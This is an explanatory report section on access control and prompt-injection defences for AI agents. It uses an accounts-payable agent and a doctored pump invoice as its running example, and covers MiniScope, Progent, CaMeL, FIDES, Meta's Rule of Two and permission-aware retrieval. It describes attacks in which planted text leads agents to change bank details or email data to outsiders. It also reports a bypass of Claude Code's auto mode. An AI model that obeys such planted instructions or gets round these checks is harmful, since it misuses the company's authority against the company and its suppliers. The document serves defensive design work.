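Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that the system accepts as proof that its holder may access a named object. The restricted tokens that an agent can pass to a sub-agent work much the same way. A ticket can limit access to little more than one invoice, but a person or program must decide what each ticket allows, and tickets are harder to revoke than roles. A company could use the role to set the outer limits, an attribute-based rule to check each draft, and tickets to give sub-agents access.

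### Limits on single calls and on combinations

Order 4471 is for 40 pumps at €1,200 each, or €48,000, but the invoice bills for 44, or €52,800. A rule that caps the payment draft at the order total blocks the extra €4,800. Another rule can require the account number in the call to match the one on file. A limit of one draft per invoice would stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice, even if each payment passed the other two rules.

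Time limits on access are most useful when the access ends with the task. Microsoft recommends giving an agent a stable identity with a minimal standing role, plus temporary permissions that end automatically with the workflow that needed them. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws an agent's permission as soon as a subtask closes, so the agent can't use it in the next one. An expiry time alone gives weaker protection against a fast agent, so the company should also limit the number or total value of calls.

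A limit on each call doesn't cap the total, just as separate limits for sub-agents don't. Permitted calls can also combine into a result that the company has forbidden:

- The company requires a director's approval above €10,000, and the agent drafts five payments of €9,600 for the same order.
- The agent may read purchase orders and may email suppliers, so it can email one supplier another's negotiated prices.
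- The agent changes a supplier's bank account and then drafts an ordinary payment to it, as could have happened with the €48,000 draft.

A check that looks at one call at a time will approve every step of a harmful sequence if each call is allowed on its own, so the control needs a record of earlier calls. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of calls. Its guarantee assumes the restrictions are adequate and the system decides on requests one at a time. Even then, the control can only connect calls it observes. If one agent reads confidential prices and passes them to another that emails them, a separate monitor for each agent may miss the connection.

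Surapani and colleagues identify limiting combinations of actions as one of the field's main unsolved problems. For well-known combinations, companies can use an older control called separation of duties. If no single agent can both edit bank details and draft payments, the company doesn't need to watch for one agent doing both, although two agents could still do so together.

### When the task's path isn't known in advance

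An agent often works out which permissions a task needs as it goes, whereas the subtraction at the start of this section used a fixed list. If it finds 44 pumps on the invoice and 40 on the order, it could look up the delivery record, ask the supplier, or send the invoice, order and contract to an outside document-analysis service. Each plan needs different permissions, and the last one would disclose negotiated prices.

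Zhou and Zhang put this formally. Let A(π) be the permissions that plan π requires and G the permissions in the current grant. The system should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

A(π) ⊆ G,

which means that every permission the plan requires is already in the grant. A tool that calculated the exact permissions for the outside service would find no excess authority, since that plan needs all of them. But if the delivery record answers the question, the company has granted more access than the goal required. Sometimes neither plan is clearly less intrusive. Reading a confidential contract and emailing the supplier expose different things, and the company has to decide which it minds more.

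A company could respond by having the agent write a plan and the system grant exactly the permissions that plan requires. This suits routine invoices, which are handled in much the same way every day. With the pumps, however, the discrepancy appears only after the agent has started, so the original permissions are too narrow. The agent may also write a plan that is more intrusive than necessary, and the system would still grant all the access it requires.

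Alternatively, the agent can start with little access and request more when it needs it, such as the delivery record when it finds the mismatch. This handles needs that nobody predicted, but somebody has to judge the requests, and a doctored invoice can prompt a request that looks much like a legitimate one.

Giving an agent broad access and monitoring its actions avoids interruptions, and the logs show which permissions it uses. This works for drafts that the company can delete, but it works badly for emails and payments, because the company may notice a mistake only after they have gone out. Oso recommends a safer version, which starts agents in read-only mode and uses the logs to set later permissions. Read access to sensitive data can still do harm if the agent has any way to send that data out.

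Zhou and Zhang suggest combining the approaches in stages. The company first authorizes limited exploration. The agent then looks for an adequate plan using the access it already has, and requests more only if it can't find one. The accounts-payable agent could have standing permission to read orders and deliveries and permission to draft payments up to the order total, but would have to ask before doing anything else. This seems the best option for mostly routine work, because the agent makes requests only for unusual invoices.

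### MiniScope: permissions for a plan

MiniScope grants permissions for a plan and asks the user about any new ones. Zhu and colleagues designed it for an assistant that connects to a person's email, calendar and similar services. It works in six steps:

1. MiniScope reads each service's public documentation and records which OAuth scopes permit which methods.
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If everything scope A permits is also permitted by scope B, and B permits more, then B ranks above A.
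3. The agent receives a request and submits a plan of tool calls.
4. A solver selects the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call, where a scope's cost is the number of methods it permits.
5. If the plan needs new scopes, the user can allow them always, once or for the current session, or refuse.
6. A checker intercepts each call. If the granted scopes cover it, the checker forwards the call with the user's real credentials, which the agent never receives.

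The solver's problem in step 4 is to minimise

Σ cost(s) · x(s),

where x(s) is 1 if the solver selects scope s and 0 otherwise, and at least one selected scope must permit each planned call. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse answer. Suppose an order scope permits three methods, a delivery scope permits three others, and a matching scope permits four, including the one order method and the one delivery method in the plan. The separate choices permit six methods, whereas the matching scope permits four. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, more than one route through the hierarchy authorizes 24 of the 37 methods.

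The number of methods an agent can call is a crude measure of risk, because one method that deletes every email counts as less risky than two that read a label. Zhu and colleagues let developers use a different measure.

The MiniScope evaluation used ten real applications and requests written by a language model. For comparison, five language models also selected the scopes. The proprietary models found the minimal set 70% to 83% of the time, and the open-source ones 20% to 34%. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 12% more methods than those of MiniScope's solver. Newer models might do better, but the solver calculates the minimum for its chosen objective function, so there is little reason to use a model for this step.

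MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. On tasks involving several applications, the agent took about 4.9 seconds without it, 5.2 seconds with it and 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the permissions. These times exclude the wait for the user's answer, which could easily be the longest delay.

Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests with several kinds of user to estimate the number of prompts. Between 18% and 60% of requests led to a confirmation, depending on the user's habits. A user simulated by a language model saw about a quarter as many prompts as under a system with a separate permission for each method. No real people took part, so the simulation can't show how carefully anyone would read the prompts. An agent that matches invoices all day would probably generate fewer prompts, since it repeats the same few operations.

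MiniScope doesn't restrict what happens within a granted scope. If a scope permits drafting payments, a misled agent can draft one to the wrong supplier.

### Progent: permissions that change during the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, control the arguments of each call as well as the tool. Progent sits between the agent and its tools. For the pump invoice, it would work like this:

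1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a policy. The first policy might allow the agent to read today's invoices and nothing else.
2. Ordinary code compares every tool call with the policy. It applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent receives an error message and can try another way.
3. After a call, a language model judges whether the result might require a change to the policy. It makes this judgement without seeing the result, which could contain an attacker's text.
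4. If a change may be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy, such as one that also allows the agent to read order 4471.
5. A solver checks whether the old policy already allowed every call that the new one would allow. If so, the change only narrows the agent's permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval.

Allowing the agent to read order 4471 is an expansion of its access. Once the agent may draft payments, restricting those drafts to the pump maker narrows its access. If a doctored invoice leads the policy-writing model to allow changes to bank details, the solver will classify that as an expansion too. The solver can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate, but it blocks any expansion that hasn't been approved.

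Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

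The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it, although some other models completed slightly fewer. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist these attacks better on their own. Without Progent, the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 only 6.8% of the time, but adding Progent still reduced that to 0.5%.

These results came from runs that approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. Shi and colleagues also tried other settings on AgentDojo:

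- With the first policy fixed for the whole task, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time.
- Refusing every expansion gave the best security of the automatic settings.
- When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

The last result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted payments or accept a malicious address. It shows what good review could achieve but is little evidence of how an average employee would perform.

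Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, but a task can have many updates. If every task had ten updates, each with an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, 46% of tasks would need at least one approval. The AgentDojo setup also gave agents standing permission to use non-sensitive, read-only tools, which reduced the need to ask. A company with stricter rules on reading should expect more requests. Progent also needs extra model calls to write and update policies, which take time and cost money.

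### What each approach has to trust

Zhou and Zhang compare access controls by the conditions their guarantees depend on. The accounts-payable agent shows what can go wrong in each case.

| Approach | What it must trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for a plan, as in MiniScope | The scopes are fine enough, and the available plans include a good one | The narrowest payment scope covers all 400 suppliers |
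| Checks on each call, as in Progent | The right party approves expansions, and tools do what their descriptions say | A clerk approves access to bank details |
| Tokens that the holder can only narrow | The first scope is right, and the service checks the restrictions | The token correctly limits the agent to the wrong supplier |
| Rules on a history of calls | The monitor sees every relevant event | The agent sends an email through an unmonitored tool |
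| Predicted user preferences | Past choices cover the new case | The manager approved small refunds, and the system infers approval for a large one |

A correct policy can also lose its restrictions before it reaches the service. Zhou and Zhang require that credentials and checks allow only the effects that the approved policy permits. If the manager approves "€48,000 to the pump maker" but the accounting system receives a token that specifies only "payments.prepare", the system can validate the token correctly and still accept a payment to someone else. Changes to tools create the same problem. If a vendor updates the "draft payment" tool so that it releases small payments automatically, the agent gains a new power even though nobody has edited its permissions.

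Rashidi adds that every enforcement mechanism in the review relies on an honest policy author and that none addresses authoring errors. If somebody types €480,000 instead of €48,000, the system will enforce the wrong limit.

### Do narrow permissions make agents useless?

In Oso's *Least Privilege Manifesto*, Neray complains that most agents companies deploy, other than coding agents, are so restricted that they can't do anything useful. The complaint has some merit, because an agent that can't read delivery records can't resolve the pump discrepancy, and a person who has to approve every lookup might as well do the matching themselves. Neray also argues that least privilege was long impractical to apply to people, because someone would have had to study each job in detail and update its permissions as the work changed.

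Progent's results suggest that the loss depends heavily on how the company narrows access. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that chose a set of tools before the task and removed the rest. With that defence, the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded, because the defence could only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it. A rule that permits drafts to approved suppliers, up to the order total, removes little that an invoice-matching agent needs. The agent also completed more tasks when Progent's policy could expand during a task than when the policy was fixed.

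These benchmark tasks have clear goals, so the results may not apply to open-ended work. A research agent may not know which documents it needs until it has read several others. For such an agent, broad read access to non-sensitive material with very narrow permission to send or change anything is probably a better compromise than a precise list of files.

The accounts-payable agent has a narrower job than most employees, and its calls are easy to log, so Neray's practical objection is weaker here. The company can review blocked calls and ask finance staff which ones they would have allowed. If the agent keeps failing because it can't read delivery records, the company should let it read them. If the controls mostly block payments above the order total, they are stopping work that the company wanted a person to handle anyway.

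## Authorised agents misled by untrusted text

Narrow permissions can stop the accounts-payable agent from editing bank details, but the agent still has to draft payments, and it decides what to draft based on documents that outsiders wrote. If one of those documents leads it to misuse its permissions, the agent is a confused deputy, because it is using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

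### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

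According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Its code had been correct until someone added the extra permission. He favored capabilities, the unforgeable tickets described in the previous section. The customer would supply a ticket for the output file instead of its name, and a customer with no access to the billing file would have no ticket for it.

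Now suppose the accounts-payable agent still has the clerk's role, and an invoice in the pump maker's name contains an instruction to replace the bank details on file. The invoice's author has no authority over supplier records, but if the model follows the instruction, the agent uses the company's authority to change them on the author's behalf. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content borrowing the authority of the person at the top of the chain.

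Capabilities help less here than they would have at Tymshare. A programmer there had fixed which file the compiler used for each purpose, so each capability would have served only one purpose. A language model chooses among the agent's capabilities after reading the company's instructions and the invoice together, so the invoice can influence the choice.

The agent changes the account and then drafts a €48,000 payment to it. All the usual checks pass.

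| Check | Why it passes |
|---|---|
| Identity | The certificate is valid and belongs to the accounts-payable agent. |
| Delegation | The token identifies the finance manager and the agent, and the manager did ask the agent to process invoices. |
| Permission to edit bank details | The clerk's role includes it. |
| Permission to draft the payment | The supplier is approved, the amount equals the order total, and the account matches the one now on file. |

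Surapani and colleagues suggest using two records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where information came from and where it can go. The invoice mailbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers' text reaches the agent through it. The checks in the table use only the first record.

### Deception, mistakes and harmful requests

The log entry "accounts-payable agent changed the pump maker's bank details" could describe three different failures.

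| Failure | What happened | Evidence that identifies it | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent was deceived | An invoice contained the instruction | The instruction appears in material the agent read, and nobody at the company asked for the change | Keep outside text from influencing sensitive calls |
| The agent made a mistake | It updated the wrong supplier's record | Neither the request nor the documents called for that change | Check values against other records, test the agent, make changes reversible |
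| The user asked for something harmful | A dishonest manager told it to use the manager's own account | The manager's request contains the instruction | Limit the manager's authority, require a second person's approval |

The company can't distinguish these cases using a log that contains only tool calls. It also needs the user's request and the documents that were in the model's context at the time.

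Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a partial way to sort such cases. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions flagged by its safety systems, separately for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second grade separates harmful requests from cases where the agent was deceived or made a mistake, but it doesn't separate those two from each other.

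Controls designed for one failure can be useless against another. A filter that detects planted instructions won't catch an agent confusing two suppliers with similar names. Designers of prompt injection defences usually assume that the user is honest, so these defences would treat the dishonest manager's request as a trusted instruction. Requiring a second person to confirm every new account number by phone would help with all three failures, but it covers only one kind of action.

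### Why filters and training are not enough

Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) summarises a report by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten main categories of agent risk. It attributes the problem to language models receiving their standing instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text as a single stream of tokens (units of text), with no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and the rest as data.

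Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker typed into a form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. According to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have an equally good remedy, and that defenders may only be able to make it less likely or less harmful.

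Developers can reduce the risk that untrusted text misleads an agent by training the model to give outside text less weight, filtering that text before the model reads it, marking it as untrusted, or repeating the user's request after it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) observes that such defences generally rely on learned behaviour and offer no hard guarantee. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites a test by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all twelve defences tested.

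Information-flow control tracks data through a system and limits what the data can influence and where it can go, whether or not the model has detected anything suspicious. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, apply it to agents.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading the data

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses two language models and an interpreter (a program that runs code step by step). Peters-Gill and colleagues describe how they divide the work:

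1. The planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program containing every tool call the task may need.
2. The interpreter runs the program. Results from tools go into variables, which the planning model never reads.
3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, it sends the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks which values each variable came from. Before every tool call, it checks the arguments against the company's policies.

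An invoice can't add a call to change bank details, because the planning model wrote the program before the agent opened the invoice. But the invoice can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, if the program sends discrepancies to a person, an invoice that creates or hides a discrepancy can trigger or avoid that step.

The invoice can also put false values into calls already in the plan. If the program takes the account number from the invoice and enters it in the payment, the stranger gets the money without changing the plan. Step 4 is meant to prevent this. A policy can require the account number to come from the supplier record, and the interpreter can check whether it did.

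### FIDES: tracing the invoice

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which Microsoft researchers designed for agents that choose each step as they go. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data.

Suppose the payment tool needs only an order number and an amount, and the accounting system fills in the bank account from the supplier's record. FIDES could then process the doctored invoice like this:

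1. The manager asks the agent to process today's invoices. FIDES labels the request and the company's standing instructions as trusted.
2. The agent opens the mailbox. The mailbox tool labels the invoice's text as untrusted. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
3. The main model asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to read the variable and choose the matching order from a list of open orders. The isolated model reads the planted instruction too, but FIDES forces its answer to be an item on the list.
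4. The isolated model extracts the amount, and FIDES accepts only a number. Both answers go into variables with an "untrusted" label.
5. The main model proposes a draft payment that uses the two variables. FIDES checks the labels against the company's policy. The decision to draft a payment was trusted, because the main model hadn't read any untrusted text. The policy accepts an untrusted order number chosen from the list. It also accepts an untrusted amount, since the accounting system rejects anything above the order total.
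6. The accounting system creates the draft with the account number already on file.

The instruction to change the bank details never reaches the main model. FIDES would let the model read the invoice's full text, but the model's context would then become untrusted, and the policy would block any call to change the bank details.

The invoice's author still has some influence. Costa and colleagues measure this by how much information an answer can contain. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice among 400 open orders carries fewer than nine, and free text has no fixed limit. A few bits are unlikely to contain a usable instruction, but they can still point to the wrong order. The company could then pay a real supplier for goods it never received.

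The design also doesn't help determine whether a change of bank account is genuine. If the pump maker really has moved to another bank and says so by email, FIDES blocks the update as it would a fraudulent one, and somebody has to confirm the change another way.

The confidentiality labels address a leak that permissions on single calls can miss. Say the finance team and supplier A may read one contract, and the finance team and supplier B may read another. Text based on both may go only to people on both lists:

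{finance, A} ∩ {finance, B} = {finance}.

The policy would therefore block an email to A that compared the two suppliers' prices, even if no one had deceived the agent and it had simply attached the wrong file.

FIDES doesn't prevent every leak. If the agent emails supplier A only when supplier B's price is lower, A can infer B's lower price from receiving the email. Costa and colleagues accept this because stopping such inferences would rule out too many ordinary actions. The protection also depends on correct labels. A supplier record may look like trusted company data but contain a comment that the supplier typed into a web form.

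### What the two designs achieved

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test Progent. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Removing unneeded tools at the start of each task reduced that number to 20, and FIDES with its policy checks on reduced it to zero.

The zero is partly due to how the data was labelled. A field counted as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels FIDES relied on accurately showed where attacks could appear. A company has to decide which fields are untrusted without seeing the attacks first.

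Policy checks also cost a lot of completed tasks, even when there was no attack.

| Tasks completed | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES recovered some of the loss that the checks caused, but it still completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Some failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Many of the banking tasks failed by design, because they required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Better models won't complete those tasks unless the company relaxes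 the policy.

Early tests of CaMeL also used AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was much more secure than filtering the agent's tools or marking untrusted text, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks.

An October 2026 paper shows that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. In one experiment, where each agent ran CaMeL separately, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator treated the database's contents as untrusted but included them in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent therefore followed an instruction planted in the database and emailed the summary to an outsider as well as the colleague.

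Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The instructions may not depend on anything a tool returned. The data keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving agent's planning model.

The tests covered five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks for each combination of model and setup. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the rate varied widely between models, from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. All the CaMeL results came from agents with no policies on data flows, so they show the benefit of separating the plan from the data but provide little evidence about attacks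 that falsify a value within a valid plan.

On a second benchmark, of industrial tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced completion by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest models. CaMeL also needs more detailed tool descriptions than usual, because the planning model has to write code for results it hasn't received.

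Few companies could simply switch on either design. SC Media reported in August 2026 that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can apply a simpler rule without labels or a special interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, lists three properties:

- the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
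- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

Meta's rule is that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously and must be supervised by a person or another reliable check. The rule builds on what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Willison's version is about stolen data, but Meta's third property also covers actions such as payments.

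When a supplier emails to ask when an invoice will be paid, the agent has to read the email, look up the date in the company's records and send a reply. That involves all three properties, so a person would have to approve a one-line answer. A €200 invoice that matches its order exactly would also need a person's approval.

The company could avoid this by removing one property. In Meta's example, an email assistant can send messages without approval if they go only to trusted recipients. The accounts-payable agent could similarly fill the payment date into a fixed template and send it to the address on file. The rule doesn't provide a precise test for whether this still counts as communicating with the outside world, so that is a matter of judgement.

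Splitting the work between sessions can also help, but only if no untrusted text passes from one to the next. For example, one session might read invoices and write notes that a second session uses to make payments. An instruction planted in an invoice could end up in the notes, much as one passed between agents in the CaMeL experiment.

The rule works well early in a project because a team can apply it before writing any code. It would reveal the danger in an agent that reads strangers' email and can access all the company's files. It's less suitable as the only rule for an agent that processes 200 invoices a day, since it treats both a payment date and the whole payroll as private data. Meta acknowledges that human approval suits some background processes poorly and that people may confirm a warning without thinking. It also says the rule doesn't cover an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.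 Labels like those in FIDES could serve as the "other reliable check", so that only payments that fail the policy need human approval.

### Could better models make these designs unnecessary?

Part of the case for relying on better models is that separation makes agents less useful. Newer models resist planted instructions much better than older ones, and if an attack almost never succeeds, a company may lose more from blocked tasks than from attacks.

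The best evidence for this comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI), in the versions available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model and mode. Outside the test, a successful attempt would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

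| Model | Mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode, which screens the agent's actions automatically | 0% for each |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex's automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

If the 0.09% is an average over the same three Claude models, it equals about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models themselves therefore stopped nearly all of these attacks, leaving very few for auto mode to catch.

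Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people tried 6,000 times, without success, to extract a secret by email from an assistant that used Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic paid for the Trajectory test, and the result has other limits. Ten runs of one scenario are less informative than ten different scenarios. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. If every run of a scenario ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent observations, and the upper limit would be about 4%. The right limit is probably in between. Even at a rate of 0.4%, an attacker who sent 500 doctored invoices could expect two successes.

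The attacks were also tuned to Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that was not among those in the results. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, reran 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models. Attacks that had worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones, but those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. A determined attacker would develop attacks against the model the target company uses, so the Trajectory test may understate the risk. The test also used Trajectory's own browser connection, which lacked safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into theirs. OpenAI has since updated its automatic review.

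Test results for one kind of work may not carry over to another. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded when Anthropic tested it in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers got through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An accounts-payable agent that clicks through suppliers' websites may therefore be much easier to deceive than one that receives invoices as text.

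Training agents on more attacks doesn't reliably protect them either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a result in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to bypass auto mode with Opus 5 that he said worked 80% of the time. The attack exploited the environment in which the agent ran its code. Willison later noted that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. A model that ignored every planted instruction could still be vulnerable, but a sandbox with restricted network access would limit the damage. Willison thinks the progress is real but wants more independent confirmation, and still advises against production systems in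 which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

Separation also interferes less with the work of better models, since the strongest ones lost the fewest tasks under CaMeL. A company doesn't have to apply it to everything. A good model may be enough protection for sorting invoices into folders, where a mistake is easy to undo. Changes to bank details are rare and far more dangerous, so it makes sense to block any change prompted by an email until someone has called the supplier on a known number.

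## Data architecture: what an agent can read, combine and change

Blocking a change to the pump maker's bank details protects the supplier record in the accounting system. But an agent that works with the record copies parts of it to places where that system's permissions don't apply. Data architecture here means the arrangement of sources, indexes, memory and write paths that determines what an agent can reach.

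### The route of one supplier record

The pump maker's record contains its address, its bank account and the negotiated price of €1,200 per pump, and only the finance team may read it. Suppose the company also has an assistant that answers employees' questions, and that it searches the same index as the accounts-payable agent. The price could then travel like this:

1. **Source.** The accounting system holds the original record and checks permissions on every request.
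2. **Index.** Each night, a connector copies the record's text, splits it into chunks and computes an embedding for each chunk. An embedding is a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The connector should also copy the list of people who may read the record.
3. **Prompt.** When someone asks about pump prices, the search finds the chunks closest in meaning to the question, and the harness adds them to the model's context. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
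4. **Memory.** The agent saves a note for later tasks: "The pump maker charges €1,200 per unit."
5. **Output.** The price appears in an answer, a report or an email, which the connector may later copy into the index as a new document.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes seven states of information, including collected, retrieved, remembered and acted upon. According to the paper, traditional data governance deals only with collected information, which in this example would be the original record.

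Data also travels in the other direction, along the write path, when the agent changes a record or creates a draft.

### Searching with permissions

A search engine ranks documents by how well they match a question, which has nothing to do with who may read them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, state the missing condition formally. A search for query q by user u should return document d only if

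relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy.

A test of this design used 300 synthetic documents, split equally between finance, engineering and legal departments sharing one system. In 300 searches, a user from one department asked about another's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of these searches returned at least one forbidden passage. With the check, none did, and it added only about 19 milliseconds. The check also stopped all 90 attempted prompt injections from obtaining forbidden text, because that text never reached the model. However, the design assumes that every document has the correct ownership label, which is harder to ensure on a company's shared drives than in a synthetic test set.

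There are three main places to apply the permissions.

| Design | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before or during the search | The database ranks only the documents the user may read | A wrong or outdated label lets a forbidden document through |
| Filter after the search | The database ranks everything, then a program removes forbidden results | Permitted documents never make the shortlist, or a bug skips the filter |
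| Separate indexes | Each role or department has its own index | Someone removes a shared document from one index but leaves a copy in another |

Filtering results by permission after the search can make an agent miss documents it needs. An agent that can't find a delivery record, for example, may conclude that the pumps never arrived. Suppose the index holds 50,000 chunks, a clerk is allowed to read 500 of them, and the search picks the five best matches before it filters. If permission is unrelated to relevance, there is a 95% chance (0.99⁵) that the clerk isn't allowed to read any of the five. Arceo and Narsing measured recall@5, the share of the right results that appear in the top five. With filtering after the search, nothing leaked, but recall@5 fell from 1.000 with 100 chunks to 0.002 with 50,000.

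The search can compensate by considering more candidates. In *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) estimate the extra work by dividing the number of items in the index by the number the user may read. For the clerk, that means about 100 times as many candidates. Separate indexes avoid this work but take more storage, since a document that five roles may read must be stored in five indexes. Han and colleagues found that searching a single index and then filtering the results is more efficient for users who may read most of the data.

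Where the filter runs also affects how easily a bug can bypass it. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated bugs in filters that run in application code, and 2 of 1,000 queries returned another customer's data. When the database enforced the restriction on every row, no query did. That rate partly reflects how the simulation modelled the bugs, so it isn't an estimate for real systems.

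Some products use a model to judge which passages a user should see. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for RAG, cites a confidentiality filter whose recall dropped to about 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about. A filter that misses about a quarter of confidential passages may be useful alongside a permission check, but it can't replace one.

Filtering inside the database is probably the best choice for the accounts-payable agent. The filter should apply the agent's own permissions as well as the user's.

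### When the index has old permissions

The filter may be working from an outdated copy of the permissions. Consider a buyer who loses access to the pump maker's contract:

- At 02:00, the connector copies the contract into the index, along with its list of readers, which includes the buyer.
- At 10:00, the head of purchasing removes the buyer from the list in the document system.
- At 11:00, the buyer tries to open the contract, and the document system refuses. The buyer then asks the assistant about the contract's discount terms. The index still lists the buyer as a reader, so the assistant answers.
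- At 02:00 the next day, the connector copies the new list.

The contract stayed exposed for 16 hours after the buyer lost access. The exposure can last longer if the passage remains in the buyer's conversation with the assistant. Arceo and Narsing warn that many systems carry context forward without rechecking permissions at each turn.

One remedy is to check permissions in the document system just before a passage enters the model's context. This adds a request and fails when the document system is down. Alternatively, the document system can notify the index as soon as anyone loses access. Budigi and Sirigiri favor keeping text, embeddings and permissions in one database, so that they all change together. In their benchmark, an update reached the two parts of a split system an average of 3.54 milliseconds apart. Such a short gap is mostly harmless, but a nightly copy of permissions can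 be out of date for a whole day.

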